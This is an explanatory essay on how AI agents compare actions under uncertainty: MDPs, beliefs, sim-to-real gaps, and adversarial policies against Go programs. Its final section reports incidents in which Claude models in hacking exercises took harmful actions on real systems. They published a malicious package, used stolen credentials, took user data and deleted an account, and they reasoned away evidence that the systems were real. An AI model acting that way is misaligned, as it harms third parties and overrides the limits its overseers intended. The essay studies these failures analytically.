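# Evaluating actions under uncertainty for AI agents in the real world

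## What an agent estimates when it compares actions

An AI agent is a program that observes its environment, picks an action, observes what follows and picks again. The term covers a warehouse robot, a driverless car, and a large language model (LLM) that can run commands on a company's servers. Before each action, the agent has to compare its options, usually without knowing exactly what situation it is in or what each option will lead to. Operations research, control engineering and artificial intelligence have all worked on this problem. The textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty* opens with a 1991 remark by George Dantzig, the inventor of linear programming, that planning under uncertainty was the problem that had started his research and that it was still unsolved.

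Much of this work models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process and has the agent estimate a quantity called the action value.

### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) has four parts. A state is a description of the environment at one moment, complete enough for the task. An action is something the agent can do in that state. The dynamics give the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. A reward is a number that scores each step, positive for what the designer wants and negative for what the designer wants to avoid, such as damage. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

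A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. In an MDP the agent observes the state itself, so the policy assigns an action to each state.

*Decision Processes*, a later section of the same textbook, works through a small example. Every weekend Sam is either healthy or sick, and can relax or go to a party. Sam estimates the rewards and probabilities, and the last column is calculated from them.

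| State | Action | Reward now | Chance of being healthy next | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Relax | 7 | 95% | 35.10 |
| Healthy | Party | 10 | 70% | 35.71 |
| Sick | Relax | 0 | 50% | 23.81 |
| Sick | Party | 2 | 10% | 22.0 |

Going by the reward column alone, Sam should party every weekend. The last column recommends something else for a sick Sam.

### The action value

The action value is the total future reward an agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. Its usual symbol is Q(s, a):

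Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action being considered, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. A possible next state is written s′, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads there, and V(s′) is the total reward the agent expects from s′ onwards if it follows its policy. Σ means adding up over all possible next states, so the sum is the average value of the next state, weighted by probability. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones.

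Sam's table uses γ = 0.8. For a sick Sam who relaxes, the formula gives 0 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 35.71 + 0.5 × 23.81) = 23.81. Partying gives an immediate reward of 2 but leaves a 90% chance of another sick weekend, and its value is only 22.0. The best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick.

When Sam is healthy, partying is worth 35.71 and relaxing 35.10. This small difference depends on Sam's guess that a healthy person who parties stays healthy 70% of the time. If the true figure is 55%, relaxing is the better choice, worth about 32.8 compared with about 32.3 for partying. An agent can apply the formula correctly and still pick the worse action because one of the inputs is wrong.

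An action's value also depends on what the agent will do later. Driving onto an icy road has a higher value if the agent will follow a careful policy at the next bend than if it will follow a reckless one.

The discount factor γ determines how much future rewards and losses count in an agent's estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) gives the example of a reward of 1 that counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, with γ = 0.99, which nudges the agent towards finishing sooner. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.95 that acts ten times a second is planning for roughly two seconds. That may be long enough for a robot hand, but not for tasks where damage surfaces late. At γ = 0.95, a loss of $50,000 that appears 200 steps from now counts as about $1.75. If a task has a known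 end, the designer can avoid this problem by setting γ to 1.

Once an agent has the action values, the standard rule is to take the action with the highest one, but getting the values is the hard part. If the agent has the full table of rewards and probabilities, it can start from arbitrary values and apply the formula repeatedly until they settle, which is how the textbook arrives at Sam's figures. If it lacks the table, it can learn the action values directly from experience, or learn the probabilities first and compute the values from those. Murphy notes that learning the values directly may take a great many interactions with the environment, which is a problem when each one is expensive.

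An agent that runs on a language model reads text and writes its next action as text, normally without doing any of this arithmetic. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, examined whether such models still represent something like an action value internally. They tested three fairly small open models on two tasks: a 5-by-5 grid in which the model sees only the adjacent cells, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. For each task, they trained a linear probe, a simple statistical readout, to rank the available actions from the model's internal activations.

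In the grid, the probe found the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of situations. The model chose the best move while the probe missed it in less than 2%. In the shop, the figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%. The models may not have used the rankings that the probe extracted, and they are well behind the best models of late 2026. But when Luo and colleagues shifted the activations in the direction associated with higher value, the largest model's average shop score rose from 0.358 to 0.452, so the information probably has some effect on the choice. At least in these models, a poor action is weak evidence that the model had no good estimate.

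### Partial observation and belief

In an MDP, the agent may be unsure what its action will do, but it always knows the current state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) drops that assumption. Its example is a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but unable to tell which from where it stands. The paper models such cases as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the state is hidden and the agent receives observations that depend on the state but may be incomplete or wrong.

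The agent can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it may be in. After each step, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule. For every state, it calculates how likely its last action was to lead there, multiplies that by how likely the state was to produce the observation it just received, and rescales the results so they sum to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent starts with a probability of one third on each of those three. It then tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its belief is now 10% for the first square, 45% for the second and 45% for the fourth. After another move east and still no goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to 74%. The agent learns a good deal from not seeing the goal,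 because a move east from the second square would probably have taken it there.

An agent could save computation by keeping only the most probable state and acting as though it were certain, but Kaelbling and colleagues judged this "not sufficient in general". A lost agent should perhaps read a sign or ask for directions, but it has no reason to do either if it ignores its uncertainty.

With a belief b in place of a known state, the value of an action becomes an average over the belief. In the form that Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, use, with sums in place of their integrals:

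Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′)

The first sum runs over states, and b(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s. The second runs over the observations o that the agent might receive next, and b′ is the belief it would hold after each one. The formula has the same form as the earlier one, but here an action can be worth taking purely because of how it changes the belief, even if it changes nothing in the environment.

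Exact solutions are infeasible for most realistic problems because the agent would have to plan over every belief it might come to hold. Murphy describes common substitutes, such as treating the last few observations as if they were the state, or summarising the past with a neural network that has an internal memory. Agents that use such networks often do well, but they typically do not plan to gather information because the networks do not explicitly represent the agent's uncertainty.

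*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) applies the same description to language-model agents. The hidden state includes database contents and user preferences, the actions are replies and tool calls, and the observations are user messages and tool outputs. The agent works from its conversation history and, in longer deployments, an external memory.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, argue that these memories usually repeat the mistake of keeping only the most probable state. For example, after an online service times out several times, an agent might store the conclusion that the service has failed, although a temporary limit on requests would explain the timeouts equally well. It then avoids the service in later sessions, so it never makes the observation that would correct the record. Liao and colleagues propose storing the competing explanations,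 each with its own probability, and capping every probability at 0.99 so that nothing becomes certain. They treat each probability separately and do not require them to sum to one. This helps the agent keep alternatives open, but it also means that the stored probabilities cannot be used directly as b(s) in the formula above.

### Chance uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty

A probability can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Chance (aleatoric) uncertainty is uncertainty about outcomes that remains even when the agent knows the environment perfectly. Knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty comes from not knowing the environment, and more evidence can reduce it.

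*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) offers an everyday case of each. The first is the flip of a coin. The second is the question whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might put 50% on each answer, exactly as with the coin, but a dictionary settles the matter and no dictionary helps with the coin. (It means head.)

Most practical predictions involve both chance and uncertainty about the probabilities. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of a command to turn off the lights that works 90% of the time and otherwise fails because of network delays or system errors. If the agent knows the 90% figure, its remaining uncertainty comes from chance. If it has sent the command only five times, it is also unsure of the figure.

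The boundary between chance and missing knowledge can shift. Someone who knew a coin's complete physical state could predict the flip with better than even odds, so what had been chance would become missing knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from this case that the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the uncertainty in an ambiguous request is irreducible for a language-model agent that must answer at once, but reducible for one that may ask what the user meant. They also cite experiments in which numerical estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so a system that reports them separately may be measuring the same thing twice.

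Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too crude, and propose starting from the decision instead. They define uncertainty as the loss an agent still expects after choosing the best action given its beliefs, and the reducible part as the amount by which further data would lower that loss. This view seems more useful for an agent that has to act. In an expected value, a 2% chance counts the same whether it comes from randomness or from ignorance. The difference matters when the agent decides whether to gather more information before acting, since information can only reduce ignorance.

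### A running example: deleting a database

The following case is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A company asks an agent to free disk space on a server. The agent finds a large database. Its belief is 0.98 that the database is a test copy, which nobody needs, and 0.02 that it is the live database, on which the company's business depends. The agent has four options, with results in dollars:

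| Action | Test copy (0.98) | Live database (0.02) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | +100 | −50,000 | −902 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Back up, then delete | +70 | −1,030 | +48 |
| Ask a person, who always answers correctly | +80 | −20 | +78 |

Freeing the space is worth $100. A backup costs $30, and if the database turns out to be live, interrupting and restoring it costs another $1,000. Asking takes $20 of someone's time, and the agent then deletes the database only if it is a test copy. All the outcomes occur quickly, so γ is 1.

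Each expected value is the average of the two results, weighted by how likely the agent believes each one is. For deleting at once, this is 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × (−50,000) = 98 − 1,000 = −902. For the backup it is 68.60 − 20.60 = 48, and for asking it is 78.40 − 0.40 = 78.

Asking also illustrates the second half of the belief formula. The question earns nothing and costs $20, but it gives the agent a new belief. With probability 0.98 the agent learns that it can safely collect $100, and with probability 0.02 it learns that it should leave the database alone, which is worth $0. The total is −20 + 98 + 0 = 78, as before. Checking before acting can be worthwhile here because the doubt is knowledge uncertainty. Whether the database should be left alone is already settled, and somebody at the company knows the answer.

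If the agent plans only for the most likely case, it compares the values in the test-copy column (100, 0, 70 and 80) and deletes at once, since that scores highest. It will be right 98 times out of 100, but over a thousand such databases it would gain $98,000 on the 980 test copies and lose $1,000,000 on the 20 live ones. *Planning with Uncertainty* points out that an agent has to consider what may happen as well as what is most likely, because some outcomes are far worse than others.

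How sure would the agent have to be? Let p be the probability that the database is live. Deleting at once is then worth

(1 − p) × 100 − p × 50,000 = 100 − 50,100p

and doing nothing is worth 0. Deleting is better only if p is below 100/50,100, which is just under 0.2%, or about 1 in 500. The general form is the possible gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so the threshold falls as the potential damage grows. At 2%, the agent's doubt is ten times too large. Against the option of asking, the requirement is stricter still: deleting at once wins only if p is below 20/50,000, or 0.04%.

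These thresholds apply if the agent should maximise the average outcome, where one loss of $50,000 cancels out 500 gains of $100. If such a loss would ruin the owner, they may prefer a risk measure that gives the worst outcomes more weight.

They also assume that the table lists every situation that matters. The database might be a third thing, say the only surviving archive of last year's accounts, and an agent that has never considered that possibility in effect gives it a probability of zero. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats doubt about whether the variables and categories are adequate as a separate kind of uncertainty.

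Even within the two listed situations, an agent needs a lot of experience to tell whether the risk is below a threshold of 0.2%. If 0.2% of the databases that look like this one were live, an agent could delete 1,500 of them at random and still have about a 5% chance of never deleting a live one.

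## Why estimates that work in a simulator fail outside it

Board-game programs estimate action values very well. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind developed for chess, shogi and Go, learned by playing against itself, and KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, works in much the same way. A neural network takes a position and returns promising moves and an estimate of who will win. The program then uses lookahead, which means predicting the results of several actions before choosing one. It follows the promising moves, the likely replies and the answers to those replies, and uses the network to estimate who will win from the positions it reaches.

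### What a board game provides

Lookahead works so well in board games partly because the rules are exact. The program can compute exactly which position a sequence of moves leads to, even 30 moves ahead. A robot that plans to push a cup across a table has only approximate figures for the cup's weight and the table's friction. Its prediction for the second push starts from the slightly wrong result of the first, and the errors build up.

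In a simulated board game, the agent also sees the whole board. An agent that sees only part of its situation can make a perfect plan for a situation it isn't in. For example, if it mistakes a live database for a test copy, it may correctly predict the effects of deleting a test copy and still ruin the company by deleting the live data.

A program can try terrible moves in a game and see what happens, because losing does no harm and the next game starts from an empty board. Outside games, some mistakes are permanent, and nobody would let an agent delete live databases repeatedly to learn how bad the results are. Data about bad actions is therefore scarce, and the estimates for those actions are often little better than guesses.

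The rules of Go define who has won, but for most real tasks a designer has to decide what counts toward the score, and anything the designer forgets has a weight of zero. For example, an agent rewarded only for free disk space has no reason to avoid deleting files people need, such as the accounts.

The board also stays the same while the program computes. But a car travelling at 54 km/h moves 7.5 metres during half a second of computation, so its plan may be based on a position it has already left.

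Even when an agent can simulate the exact rules, its estimates can be badly wrong in positions unlike those in training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and KataGo rates the ring as safe when the opponent is about to capture it. The attack works even when KataGo makes 10 million search steps per move, and one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry it out without a computer. KataGo's search used the exact rules, so the mistake was in the network's estimates of the positions the search reached.

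*Adversarial policies in Go* reports the same weakness in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and other strong programs. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspected that the type of neural network these programs share was the cause, so they trained a Go program with a different type, but it lost to the same attack. They consider self-play the likely cause, since a program that only plays against a copy of itself may never learn to judge such rings.

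KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, but a newly trained opponent still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, at 65,536 search steps per move. The weakness may well persist. The Chinese champion Ke Jie said in August 2026 that deliberately chaotic play now beats the top programs, but the evidence is weak because the source is a user-submitted post, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, also beat KataGo 2–1 in July, as 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). That match has little bearing on the ring weakness, because the deciding game was an ordinary contest for territory. Shin also had a two-stone head start, which gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of that game.

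### Four gaps between simulator and world

A simulator is a program that stands in for the real environment in training, planning or testing. It offers some of the conveniences of a board game, such as free restarts. According to *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025), agents that learn by trial and error do so mostly in simulators, because real data is limited and real failures can be unacceptable. The survey defines the sim-to-real gap as a policy's score in the simulator minus its score in the real world, and traces it to differences in observations, actions, transitions and rewards. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same four categories to agents built on language models.

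Observations in a simulator are often cleaner than real ones. A simulated robot may receive the exact position of every object, while a real one has a camera image that is noisy, slightly late and partly blocked. A software agent trained on clean English requests will, once deployed, encounter typing errors, irrelevant pasted text and faulty speech transcripts.

The same choice can lead to different actions in a simulator and in the real world. Many robot simulators offer a simplified set of movements and carry them out instantly, but real motors take time to respond, so a gripper may close after the object has rolled on. Software agents choose among tools, which are programs and online services they can call. A benchmark might offer a few clearly distinct tools, whereas a company has many that overlap. Liu and colleagues suggest testing for this by adding a decoy tool that has the same name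 as the right one but missing or wrong instructions.

A transition gap means that the same action in the same state leads to different results in a simulator and in the real world. *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Sun, 2025) gives the example of CARLA, a driving simulator that has very detailed scenery but reproduces changes in tyre grip poorly. Policies trained in it become unstable on slippery surfaces. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of batteries, which simulators rarely model. A real battery's voltage drops when a robot accelerates hard, so the robot's joints produce less force than they did in the simulator. For software agents, simulated tools tend to return complete answers at once, while real services time out, send partial responses or refuse requests that come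 too quickly.

Rewards can leave out part of what people want. A simulated robot arm might score points for speed while its joints never wear out. Aljalbout and colleagues say simulators often omit wear, too. A software benchmark may count only correct answers, so an agent trained on it has no reason to prefer a cheap, fast tool to an expensive, slow one.

The sources disagree about which of these gaps does the most damage. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tested seven models on 15,456 tasks, each with a disturbance in one part of the tool-use process, and found that disturbed tool outputs caused the most trouble. Liu and colleagues call the reward gap the most damaging in one passage and the transition gap in another. The boundaries between the gaps are partly conventional, since a partial response from a service could count as a bad observation or a bad transition. The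 ranking also depends on how severely each study disturbs each part.

### Requests in other languages

Language provides a measured example of an observation gap. Liu and colleagues reproduce results from *Lost in Execution* (2026), in which Zheng Luo and colleagues gave five models tool-calling tasks in several languages. The share of errors was:

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
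| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

In a typical failure, the model interprets the request correctly and picks the right tool, but copies a value in the user's language into a field that accepts only English. For example, it might enter 北京 where the tool needs "Beijing". Every model made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although far less Igbo text is available for training, so poor comprehension is unlikely to be the main cause.

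A developer who tested only in English would have chosen Granite, which had the lowest error rate, and rejected GPT-5 as one of the two worst. But GPT-5 was the best of the five for Chinese-speaking users.

The correct language for a function's inputs depends on the interface, and the user's message may not indicate which one it needs, so telling the agent always to use English would not solve the problem. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a Spanish speaker orders food and the model selects the right function but enters the details in English when the ordering system needs Spanish.

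Newer models still do worse outside English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) translated a benchmark of simulated phone tasks, such as managing email and calendars, into ten languages and tested seven agents, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The share of tasks an agent solved in at least one of three attempts was 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower than in English. The researchers attribute about 55% of the drop to the agents, 35% to faulty translations and 10% to the automatic grading, so the raw figures overstate the agents' weakness. Outside English, the agents also looked up more information and made fewer changes.

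### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, which goes back to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, gives an upper limit on how far a simulator's errors can distort a policy's predicted score. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) proves a version suited to language-model agents, as background to a simulated task of managing two workers in Cairo. This version lets each event depend on everything that has happened so far, so it does not need the Markov assumption.

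An agent follows a fixed policy for H steps and ends with a score between 0 and R_max. The one-step error ε is the largest difference between the simulator's probability and the true probability for anything that could happen next. If a command fails 3% of the time in reality and 2% of the time in the simulator, and the two are otherwise identical, ε is 1%. The argument then takes four steps:

1. Run the real environment and the simulator side by side from the same starting point. Until something different happens, the agent has seen the same things in both runs, so it can take the same action in both.
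2. Match the random events in the two runs so that they agree as often as possible, without changing the probabilities within either run. At each step, they then differ with probability ε.
3. The chance that the runs ever differ is at most the sum of these one-step chances.
4. If the runs never differ, their scores are equal. If they do, the scores can be at most R_max apart.

Multiplying the chance of a difference by the largest possible difference gives the lemma:

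|real expected score − simulated expected score| ≤ R_max × Σ E[ε]

The sum runs over the H steps, and E[ε] is the average one-step error over the situations this policy reaches in the real environment.

If the simulator's error is 1% at every step and the maximum score is 100, the simulated score can be off by at most 50 points after 50 steps. After 100 steps the limit is 100 points, which gives no information because no two possible scores differ by more than that.

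Adding up the chances overstates the problem because two runs can separate for the first time only once. The exact chance that the runs have separated is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%, after 50 steps and 63.4% after 100, so the limits fall to 39.5 and 63.4 points. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a similar improvement for discounted rewards. The improvement is largest when errors are large or the horizon is long.

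In the one-step database example, deleting immediately can lose $50,000 or gain $100, a difference of $50,100. If the agent's 2% estimate that the database is live is off by one percentage point, its estimate of the value of deleting is off by $501. The outcomes of asking a person differ by only $100, so the same error changes the estimated value of asking by $1. An agent therefore needs much more accurate probabilities to evaluate actions whose outcomes differ widely in value.

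If the agent collects a reward at every step, the maximum total also grows with the number of steps, and the limit grows with the square of that number. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the equivalent for discounted rewards, where the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 lengthens that horizon from 20 steps to 100 and makes the limit 25 times as large for the same one-step error. Small errors in the reward matter less because their effect grows only in proportion to the horizon, but omitting a $50,000 loss from the reward is not a small error.

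These figures are all worst cases. Errors can cancel out, and a run that departs from reality may still end with nearly the same score. Developers also seldom know ε. Ahmed and Khalil did not estimate it for their own simulator, so the lemma gives them no numerical guarantee.

### Accuracy where the agent goes

The lemma weights each error by how often the policy reaches the states where it occurs. A driving simulator with the wrong physics for ice does no harm if the car only drives in Singapore, but a small error at a junction the car crosses every day matters at each crossing. A simulator with good average accuracy can therefore be poor for a particular agent, and one with poor average accuracy can be good for it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses a similar sum of errors along the policy's path.

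This becomes a problem when the policy changes. Suppose a developer checks a simulator against records of cautious driving and then uses it to train a faster driver. The faster car will enter bends at speeds that are not in the records, and the developer has not checked the simulator at those speeds. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* includes a second version of the lemma for this case, with an extra term for how far the new policy differs from the one that collected the data.

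The situations and actions represented in a model's data are usually called its coverage. Ahmed and Khalil point out that the error in covered situations falls roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it. Repeating the same observations does not reduce the error in situations outside the data. Training can even steer a policy towards those situations because, as Aljalbout and colleagues warn, a policy may score well in a simulator simply by exploiting its inaccuracies.

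### How far ahead to plan

When an agent looks ahead k steps, it replaces part of its rough estimate of the future with explicit predictions. It still needs an estimate for everything after step k, but discounting reduces the effect of any error in that estimate. However, errors in the predictions accumulate over those k steps.

Suppose the total future reward is between 0 and 100, γ is 0.95, and the estimate at the end of the lookahead is off by at most 20. Using the lemma for the predicted part, the total error is at most 100kε + 20 × 0.95^k:

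| Steps of lookahead | Perfect model | 0.1% error per step | 1% error per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 13.0 | 22.0 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 51.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10.1 | no useful limit |

With a perfect model, looking further ahead always lowers the limit. With an error of 0.1% per step, the limit is lowest at around 45 steps and then rises. At 1%, it never falls below the 20 points the agent started with, so it gives no reason to look ahead. Some lookahead with such a model may still help in practice, since real errors are usually smaller than the limit.

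A Go program has a perfect model of the game, but it does not discount future values, so an error in an estimate does not shrink when it comes from deeper in the search. If the network misevaluates a ring of stones, more search corrects the error only if it reaches a position that the network evaluates correctly.

A common compromise is to make many short predictions instead of a few long ones. Lin and Sun describe model-based policy optimisation, which trains several world models (learned predictors of what will follow an action) on real data. It then generates short rollouts, or predicted sequences of future states, starting from states the agent has visited. The predictions have little time to drift from reality, and the agent keeps collecting real data in between.

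### What randomising the simulator repairs

Developers can also train the agent in many versions of a simulator. In domain randomisation, they randomly vary the lighting, textures, friction, weights or sensor noise within a range for each training run, hoping that the real world will look like one more variation. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the idea to software agents by training them on tasks with noisy requests, distractor tools, misleading tool descriptions and temporary failures.

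Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in a policy's results between the two. Randomising the simulator's settings during training mainly reduces the performance gap and does not make the simulator accurate. For example, a robot that has learned to walk on simulated floors ranging from slippery to rough can cross a new floor even if nobody has measured its friction.

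Da and colleagues report that randomising too many features at once can destabilise training, so developers start with easy conditions and widen the range as the policy improves. A policy that has to work at every friction level may also be more cautious than necessary on the floor where it is deployed.

The larger limitation is that developers can only vary what the simulator contains. If it treats every object as rigid, it will be wrong about cloth whatever the friction setting. Simulated people usually follow fixed patterns of movement, and changing their walking speed will not produce a pedestrian who turns back in the middle of the road to pick up a phone. A developer could vary the names and sizes of databases on thousands of simulated servers, but if no database holds the only copy of last year's accounts, the agent gets no practice with that case.

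The Go experiments show that adding training examples can protect a program against only a narrow range of attacks. Training KataGo on hand-made ring positions stopped it from losing to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further, using 8% as much computation as the defence had taken, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. They also alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, then used a ring with a longer shape to beat the final program in 81% of games at 512 search steps per move. It did worse when the program searched more.

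## Establishing what situation the agent is in

An agent trained in simulators may be unable to tell, once it is deployed, whether it is still in one. This hardly matters for harmless actions, but it can determine whether a destructive one, such as deleting a database, is acceptable. The agent can treat whether it is in a simulator as a hidden state and update its belief as it gathers evidence.

### Updating the belief

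Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability of one possibility divided by the probability of the other. Suppose an agent gives a 5% chance that the system in front of it is real and 95% that it is a test. The odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The agent then notices a sign that is 20 times likelier on a real system than in a test. The rule is to multiply:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the sign if real ÷ chance of the sign if a test)

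The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 20, so the odds become 20 to 19, a probability of 51%. A second independent sign of the same strength raises the odds to 400 to 19, or 95%.

"Independent" means that, within each kind of system, seeing the first sign does not make the second more likely. Signs often fail this condition. Suppose one test in 20 reproduces every detail of a real system, and the other tests reproduce none. The first sign has a likelihood ratio of 20, because only one test in 20 would show it. But any test that shows the first sign also shows the second, so the second has a ratio of 1 and does not change the odds.

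| | Before | After one sign | After two signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent signs | 5% | 51% | 95% |
| One test in 20 reproduces both signs | 5% | 51% | 51% |
| The agent explains both signs away | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The agent in the last row stays at 5% because it reasons that a good simulation would show each sign too. This would be correct only if every test showed the same signs. Only the elaborate replicas do, and they are rare, while each sign rules out all the plain tests.

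Even this agent should not delete anything, and it can decide that without settling whether the database is live. With the stakes of the database example, deleting has a positive expected value only if the chance of a live database is below about 0.2%. At 5%, the expected value is 100 − 50,100 × 0.05, or −$2,405. To get from 5% to below 0.2%, the agent would need evidence about 26 times more likely in a test than on a live system.

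In the database example, the agent starts with a 2% probability that the database is live. If it sees a new customer order arrive, which is 20 times more likely in a live database than in a test copy, that probability rises to 29%. The expected value of deleting the database then falls from −$902 to about −$14,400.

### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models misjudged what situation they were in. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. None of the prompts set limits on where to search.

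Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into an unrelated third party's system and stopped when it recognised a real company. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also entered a third party's system during an exercise that it tried eight times to abandon.

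When Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (the harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). The models had received false information, and such exercises often include realistic detail, so a target's realism was not clear evidence that it was real.

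In September Anthropic changed its diagnosis to biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when that could do harm). The company said it should not have used what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed. It still thinks that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

### How the models handled the evidence

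The researchers used two main tests to look beyond the models' own explanations. In the first, they showed individual tool outputs from the incident to fresh copies of the same model, one output per copy and without the rest of the run, and asked whether the output looked like it came from a real or a simulated system. In the second, they replayed a run from a chosen point after editing the evidence in it to see whether the model's actions changed.

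Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly interpreted new evidence as coming from real systems in only 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and ignored the question of whether the systems were real in 27%.

Part of this difference is legitimate. The prompt gave the original model a good reason to expect a simulation, and the fresh copies had not read it. They also had to answer a direct question, whereas the 1% figure covers only remarks that the model made unprompted. But the model's expectation should have weakened as contrary evidence accumulated, and instead it grew stronger. The researchers paused the run at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this possibility peaked at about 88% shortly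 after the model had decided to publish the package, then fell to about 15% by action 250 of almost 1,900.

In one of these exchanges, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. The question contained no new evidence, so under Bayes' rule it gave the model no reason to lower its estimate. With the stakes of the database example, the lower figure would still have been too high to justify going ahead, since even 1% is five times the break-even point. Across all the cases in which the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers pressed it, it withdrew the admission in 56% and stopped or reduced its activity in 7%.

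Editing the evidence to show stronger signs of a real system, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it took actions outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in about 45% of replays either way. Adding a line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing by the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model behaved as if it should stop only when it was nearly certain that the system was real, whereas the break-even calculation requires it to go ahead only when it is nearly certain that the system is a test.

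After its assigned target shut down, the internal research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens (word fragments) testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It interpreted 31% of its evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while fresh copies interpreted 66% that way. It reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of replays. It eventually decided to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, but it did so again within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. When the researchers gave it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it used the command every time within four turns of losing its target. Some of the bias may therefore have come from having no acceptable way to give up.

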